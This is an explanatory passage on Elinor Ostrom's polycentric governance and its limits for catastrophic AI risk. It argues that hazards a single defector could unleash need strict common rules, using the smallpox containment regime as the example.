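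Ostrom used the term "polycentric" for systems with many overlapping authorities, each free to make some of its own rules. Her research on American policing in the 1970s found no large, centralized department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighborhoods, though services such as crime laboratories suited larger organizations. Polycentric governance can reduce several of the dangers critics raise. Authorities can try different rules and copy the ones that work. A lobbyist who captures one regulator still faces the others, and no single ruler controls them all. AI governance already looks somewhat like this, with American states, the European Union, insurers and outside evaluators making demands on the same companies.

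Ostrom's successes are a weak guide to catastrophic AI risk because they involved harm that grew with the number of rule-breakers. A pasture survives if 95% of farmers respect the grazing limit. But if 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic AI system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Local experiments cannot fix this, because the world would learn from a failure too late.

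Ostrom saw a role for large authorities. The systems she described often had several levels, and she thought local efforts on climate change should accompany global agreements. Governments could therefore keep strict common rules for the few hazards that a single defector could unleash and leave the rest to many authorities. They have done something similar with smallpox. Since its eradication, the World Health Organization has approved only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the live virus, while countries run their own vaccination programs and hospitals.

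Even that narrow rule has had gaps. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. A few years later, Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments they had ordered from a company for about $100,000. Governments therefore have to worry about every company that sells DNA as well as guard the two laboratories.
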